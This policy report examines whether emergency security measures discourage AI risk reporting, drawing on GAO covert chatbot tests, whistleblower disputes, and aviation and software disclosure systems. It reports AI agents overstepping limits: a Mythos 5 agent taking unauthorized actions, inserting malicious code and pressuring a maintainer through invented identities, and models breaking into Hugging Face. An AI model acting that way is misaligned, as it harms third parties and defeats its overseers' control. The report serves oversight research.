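The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, avoided many of these problems by testing products that anyone could use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests its staff ran that spring on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack on people or infrastructure, each in less than 12 hours. Their safeguards responded every time, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got around them with common techniques. It then checked whether the plans were feasible, partly by consulting experts.

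The companies could not prepare their models for the tests or edit the results. GAO also tested four competitors, which makes it hard to argue that it singled one out. It labeled them A to D in the results instead of ranking them by name.

GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots turned it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. The claim about marginal capability therefore depends on how well GAO estimated the time the same person would have needed without AI, which it says could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The tests show that safeguards on public products failed. GAO had only the access that any customer has, so it couldn't test the models without safeguards or test unreleased models.

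An auditor that answers to the legislature can also be drawn into politics. In 2025, after GAO found that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money, House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half. Congress didn't adopt the cut, but an auditor whose budget depends on a vote risks losing funding over its findings.

### Can security backing raise an evaluator's standing?

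Supporters of a larger role for security agencies can argue the opposite, that evaluators become more credible as they become more useful to the state. An evaluator that tests only public products is independent but knows little about the models that matter most. Backing from security agencies can give it early access to those models, classified knowledge of what attackers can already do, and the attention of ministers who would not read a nonprofit's report.

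UK AISI is the best example of an evaluator that has both a security label and a good reputation among experts. Epoch AI relied on its tests of Mythos Preview a year after the government had put "security" in its name. But UK AISI also had money and skilled staff, and it published its methods. Any of these could explain its reputation better than the label does.

Research on the pandemic gives the argument some indirect support. *An anchor in troubled times* reports German surveys in which 56% agreed in September 2019, and 81% in April 2020, that political decisions should be based on science. The first survey asked about climate change and the second about the coronavirus, so the emergency may not explain the whole increase. Over the same period, agreement that scientists shouldn't get involved in politics also increased, so Germans apparently wanted science to inform political decisions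 without scientists taking part in politics.

*Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) analyzed five Finnish surveys with 5,448 respondents in all. Trust in science and scientific institutions stayed high throughout, while trust in the health ministry fell early in the pandemic. Supporters of the right-wing Finns Party were less likely to trust either the ministry or the national health institute. Most Finns evidently distinguished the experts from the ministry they advised. Americans may find it harder to distinguish CAISI's experts from the White House if CAISI's senior officials work for it.

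The United States is a less encouraging case. In Pew Research Center surveys, Republicans' confidence in scientists fell sharply between 2020 and 2023, while Democrats' fell much less. An emergency can raise trust in experts at first and still leave it divided by party.

Backing from security agencies can also damage an evaluator's reputation among the experts best able to judge it, as happened to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken a random-number generator NIST had adopted as a standard. Cryptographers had publicly pointed out the possible back door in 2007. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew it in 2014. Outside reviewers urged the agency to build enough in-house expertise to reject the NSA's advice when necessary.

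The scandal led cryptographers to question other NIST standards, including ones with no known flaw. NIST chose its next major set, the post-quantum standards, through a public competition that began in 2016. Researchers from many countries submitted designs and spent years trying to break one another's. The NSA now tells operators of the most sensitive American networks to adopt the resulting standards.

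## Does securitization make people less willing to report risks?

Officials learn about most dangerous findings because someone chose to run a test and report the result. When a result can lead to an emergency order, that person has new reasons to keep quiet. No public evidence shows that the export-control order of June 2026 stopped anyone from reporting a risk, but such evidence would be hard to find because a report that nobody made leaves no record. Several events that year did make reporting look riskier.

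### What reporters gain and risk

| Who might report | What reporting gains | What it risks | What a possible emergency order adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee | A chance to get the problem fixed | Job, shares, future work in a small industry | The warning carries more weight, but it could shut down the employer's main product |
| A company | Credibility, and less blame if harm follows | Lawsuits, inquiries, lost customers | Sales could stop within hours |
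| An outside researcher | Reputation, sometimes a cash reward | Loss of access to models, legal threats | Officials may use the finding for a measure the researcher opposes |
| A government evaluator | Influence, and a record of doing its job | Developers' cooperation, ministers' goodwill | Superiors may classify the result, and developers may share less |

An order deters reporting, but it also gives a report more force, which matters most to people whose warnings have had no effect. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats, citing *The New York Times*, say that two employees warned OpenAI executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. This was months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to the letter, executives replied that the tests had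 to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Employees in that position might have more success with a government that can stop a release.

But people who report a finding can't control the response. As far as anyone has reported, Amazon didn't ask for the June order. If securitization deters anyone, it will probably first deter people with minor or doubtful findings, who may be less willing to risk an overreaction than someone who is certain that a model is dangerous. Those reports matter because minor findings often help investigators notice a pattern before anything serious happens.

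### Not running the test

A company can also avoid having anything to report by not testing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a serious flaw. A test that would find the flaw costs 1, and repairing it costs 5. If the company doesn't test, the flaw has a 50% chance of causing an incident that costs the company 40. If it tests, repairs the flaw and tells nobody, there is a 30% chance that the story comes out and costs it 20 in lost trust.

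The table uses invented figures to show the expected cost of each choice under three policies. Under the second policy, a report has a 40% chance of leading to an order that costs the company 50. Under the third, the chance is only 10% after a prompt report, but officials always issue an order when they discover a concealed flaw or when an incident occurs.

| The company's choice | No orders | Orders follow reports | Orders mostly follow silence |
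|---|---|---|---|
| Test and report | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Test, repair and stay silent | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Don't test | 4 | 4 | 9 |

When reporting a risk leads to an order, companies do better by staying silent or by not learning about the risk at all. Under the third policy, they again do best by reporting, even though each order is just as burdensome. Companies in this example are deterred because those that report fare worse than those that don't. A severe order that falls mainly on companies that conceal risks encourages reporting.

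The table leaves out two advantages of ignorance. Nobody can leak or subpoena a result that doesn't exist, and executives can truthfully say they didn't know. A legal duty to report known dangers makes both advantages more valuable, unless the law also requires companies to look for them.

The June order doesn't match any of the three policies exactly, because the report came from another company and Anthropic couldn't have prevented it by staying silent. A developer that expects outsiders to examine its models has a reason to find their flaws first.

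### What companies saw after June

Amazon's report led to an 18-day shutdown of its partner's models. The next partner that finds a flaw may tell only the developer. Developers may also write contracts that limit what partners can test or whom they can tell. Neither response is known to have happened, so the case makes it plausible that securitization deters reporting but doesn't show that it does.

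Security specialists told Axios in June that developers who feared punishment might instead strip out abilities that defenders rely on. Alex Stamos, who organized the open letter against the order, said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Opponents of the order made these forecasts within days of it.

The treatment of Katie Moussouris gave outside researchers a more concrete warning. Axios reported that the administration cast her as a "radical Democrat" after she reviewed Amazon's findings for Anthropic. She had helped the Defense Department create its program for rewarding people who report flaws, and had served on several government advisory boards. She still published further criticism when Fable 5 returned, but a researcher with less standing, or one who depends on government contracts, might have kept quiet.

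Companies that disclosed incidents over the summer then faced inquiries. In August, Representative Greg Casar and other members of Congress asked Anthropic for the logs of three incidents it had disclosed and raised the possibility of negligence, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). Casar made a similar demand of OpenAI. Both companies answered, but Casar's office (2026) said neither answer met the standard of transparency the members had asked for.

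On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). According to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), each demand was more than 50 pages and also covered safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On October 26, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

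The FTC's investigation used ordinary powers, so it wasn't an extraordinary measure, but it could still affect what people write down. An engineer who expects investigators to read an incident report may leave out frank details about what went wrong. The agency also planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations. If those organizations include evaluators, developers may wonder whether what they tell them will stay confidential. But a consumer-protection case usually depends on whether a company misled its customers, which makes false reassurance riskier than candor. Nobody has shown that either company recorded or disclosed less because of the investigation.

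### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the competing accounts of the dismissals.

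According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, but didn't specify how. Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked it to remove the access when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material outside the company.

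The House Democrats' letter, dated October 29, added that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another outside group that examined the breach. This would fit either account, because someone leaking secrets would use disappearing messages, but so would an employee discussing safety who feared that managers would misread the conversation. The setting also deletes the messages that could show which account is right.

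Both sides may be partly right. Employees can break a rule on sensitive information while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI has not made public what the researchers shared or whether it had dismissed others for similar conduct unrelated to safety, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

Colleagues react to why they think someone was dismissed, whatever the real reason. In their letter, the three dismissed employees wrote that current employees were "afraid to speak" and that abrupt dismissals like theirs were chilling the company's open culture. They also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to end or narrow METR's work. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The letter is the most direct testimony of a chilling effect in any of these cases,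 but the three were in a dispute with the company and had already left. A survey of the remaining safety staff, or METR's record of how freely they spoke before and after the dismissals, would be better evidence.

Even if the effect is real, no source links it to emergency powers. Concerns about the audit came before the dismissals. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter that cited reporting and research suggesting OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit" of the incident. AI companies also discouraged criticism before governments had issued any orders. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it. Securitization may add to this pressure, because a company has more reason to control what information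 gets out if officials might act on it within a day.

### The evaluator that reported itself

UK AISI discovered on July 28 that models it was testing had acted against real people. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters. Models took 19 unauthorized actions across ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

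In the most serious case, an agent built on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Staff discovered the activity through an alert about unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour.

UK AISI had reasons to keep the incident quiet, because it had a reputation for competence to protect and depended on two developers whose models would look bad. It published the incident in August anyway, admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved, and said it planned an independent review by METR. It also disclosed that it had set the task up wrongly in some runs, so that there appeared to be no permitted way to finish. That disclosure made the institute look worse and the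 models' conduct a little less alarming.

The institute also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By October 1 it had tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, and could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The pause left Britain with less information about the most dangerous cyber capabilities for about two months. But the institute paused for security reasons, so this isn't evidence that people were afraid to report risks.

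The clearest case of securitization reducing outside tests came from a government request, again not from fear. According to a *Politico* report summarized in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. By October 11 the administration had reversed the request, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If these reports are right, British testers lost early access because American officials treated that access as a national-security matter.

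### Did disclosures fall after June?

Public risk reports seem to have increased. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed their own incidents soon afterward. UK AISI and NIST's CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23. In October, UK AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted its attack. On December 1, it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network, in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

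The number of reports can rise while the share of incidents reported falls. If companies reported six of ten incidents before June and twelve of thirty afterward, reports would have doubled while the share reported fell from 60% to 40%. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents occurred.

Anthropic's disclosures are stronger counterevidence than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had its own logs of the breach, so OpenAI probably couldn't have hidden it for long. Casar's office described the victims of Anthropic's incidents as "unsuspecting", so the company could have said nothing. It disclosed the incidents anyway, less than two months after an order had taken its models offline.

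Anthropic also promised more reporting as part of the settlement that ended the order. It said it would quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat intelligence with officials before publishing it. It also agreed to join the vulnerability clearinghouse that the president's June executive order had created. Anthropic opened a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

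These promises suggest that the threat of an order can increase reporting, but mostly private reporting to officials. Anthropic made them while Lutnick could still reimpose the controls. In July, Hersman (2026) wrote in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the government's "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" conduct had left little trust between officials and companies. Hersman proposed a permanent center where the two sides could share information about threats, so that they wouldn't have to invent the rules during the next crisis. A company might keep every promise and still stop volunteering uncertain findings that no agreement covers.

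### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof of the report.

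FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn of a mistake in another way, such as from radar. It can then record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
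- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

The system is acceptable partly because its immunity doesn't protect reckless pilots or keep dangerous aircraft in the air. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA's figures can't measure how often a problem occurs.

No organization plays NASA's role for AI. CAISI is part of the department that issued the June order, so a developer reporting to it is in much the same position as a pilot reporting to the FAA in 1975. Removing names would also protect people less than it does in aviation, because only a handful of companies could have filed a report about a frontier model's escape from its test environment.

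A more basic difference is that aviation's immunity covers people, not products. Pilots mainly fear losing their licenses, and immunity removes most of that fear. An AI company mainly fears losing its product, and no sensible government would promise to leave a dangerous model on sale because its developer had reported it. A system like NASA's would therefore suit employees and individual evaluators better than companies. Officials could still offer companies narrower protection, such as a fixed period to repair a flaw before any order takes effect.

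### What software security does instead

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the vendor privately and agree to wait before publishing. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, protects users while the vendor prepares a fix. A set publication date discourages the vendor from ignoring the report. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon allows 45 days.

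By that standard, the June order came very quickly, three days after the model's release. Ninety days would be too long for a serious jailbreak of a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can change its filters for everyone at once. A few days might be enough in most cases. Officials in June believed they couldn't wait that long, and a rule would need an exception for such emergencies.

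The practice doesn't suit some findings about AI. A developer can't simply patch a model's skill at hacking the way a vendor can patch a flaw in a program. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so the researcher has to decide whether to tell all of them, and each one told makes a leak more likely.

Researchers who test models without permission also risk breaking the developer's terms, which usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules (a legal safe harbor) and not to close their accounts (a technical safe harbor). The US Justice Department had already told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers work on bias or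 dangerous advice, which isn't security research in the usual sense. Later in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for such research on AI.

### Current protections for people who report AI risks

| Rule | Whom it protects | Where a protected report can go | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | Certain people inside the company, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Most other staff, and contractors |
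| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors and former staff | Company channels and public authorities, and in some circumstances the public | Doubtful help for people employed in the United States |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Not in force |
| Justice Department policy of 2022 | Good-faith security researchers | Not a reporting rule | Companies can still sue or close accounts |

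SB 53 protects covered employees who report a concern if they reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's rules. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't clearly protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR, because it doesn't list evaluators as recipients. The strongest American law on the subject therefore largely doesn't cover the contacts in dispute at OpenAI.

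The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to share assessments of catastrophic risk (Fortune, 2025). They normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Several of the break-ins of 2026 might not have met this definition, which makes the companies' decisions to disclose them more informative about their willingness to report risks.

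The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Since August 2026, the EU's general law protecting whistleblowers has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

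The United States has no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover warnings about security vulnerabilities even where no one has broken a law, and employers couldn't use confidentiality agreements to cancel its protections. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill, which will otherwise lapse in early January 2027. Anthropic's staff gained some protection incidentally when the company's shares began trading in November, because they can now use the laws that protect people who report fraud against shareholders at listed companies. Those laws would help someone who thought Anthropic had misled investors about its safeguards, but not someone who only thought the safeguards were weak.

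### Compulsory disclosure

In November Senator Mark Warner, the incoming chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for legislation that would require companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities (Walsh, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are behind a series of network outages*). The effect on reporting would depend on details that are not yet public, especially who receives the disclosures and what they may do with them.

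A duty to disclose would help companies that already want to report, because their competitors would have to do the same and investors couldn't single them out for honesty. It would also help employees, who could point to a legal obligation instead of appealing to a manager's conscience. But if the duty covered only known vulnerabilities, it would reward companies that chose not to test, like the one in the earlier example. Congress could avoid this by also requiring a minimum set of tests and letting outside evaluators check that companies had made a serious effort.

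A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure shows one way to limit how governments use the reports. It directs CISA to require operators to report major incidents within 72 hours, and generally bars governments from taking enforcement action against an operator using information they obtained only through such a report. The same rule for AI would stop officials from fining a developer based on its own disclosure. Congress would still have to decide whether officials could use that disclosure to take the model off the market.
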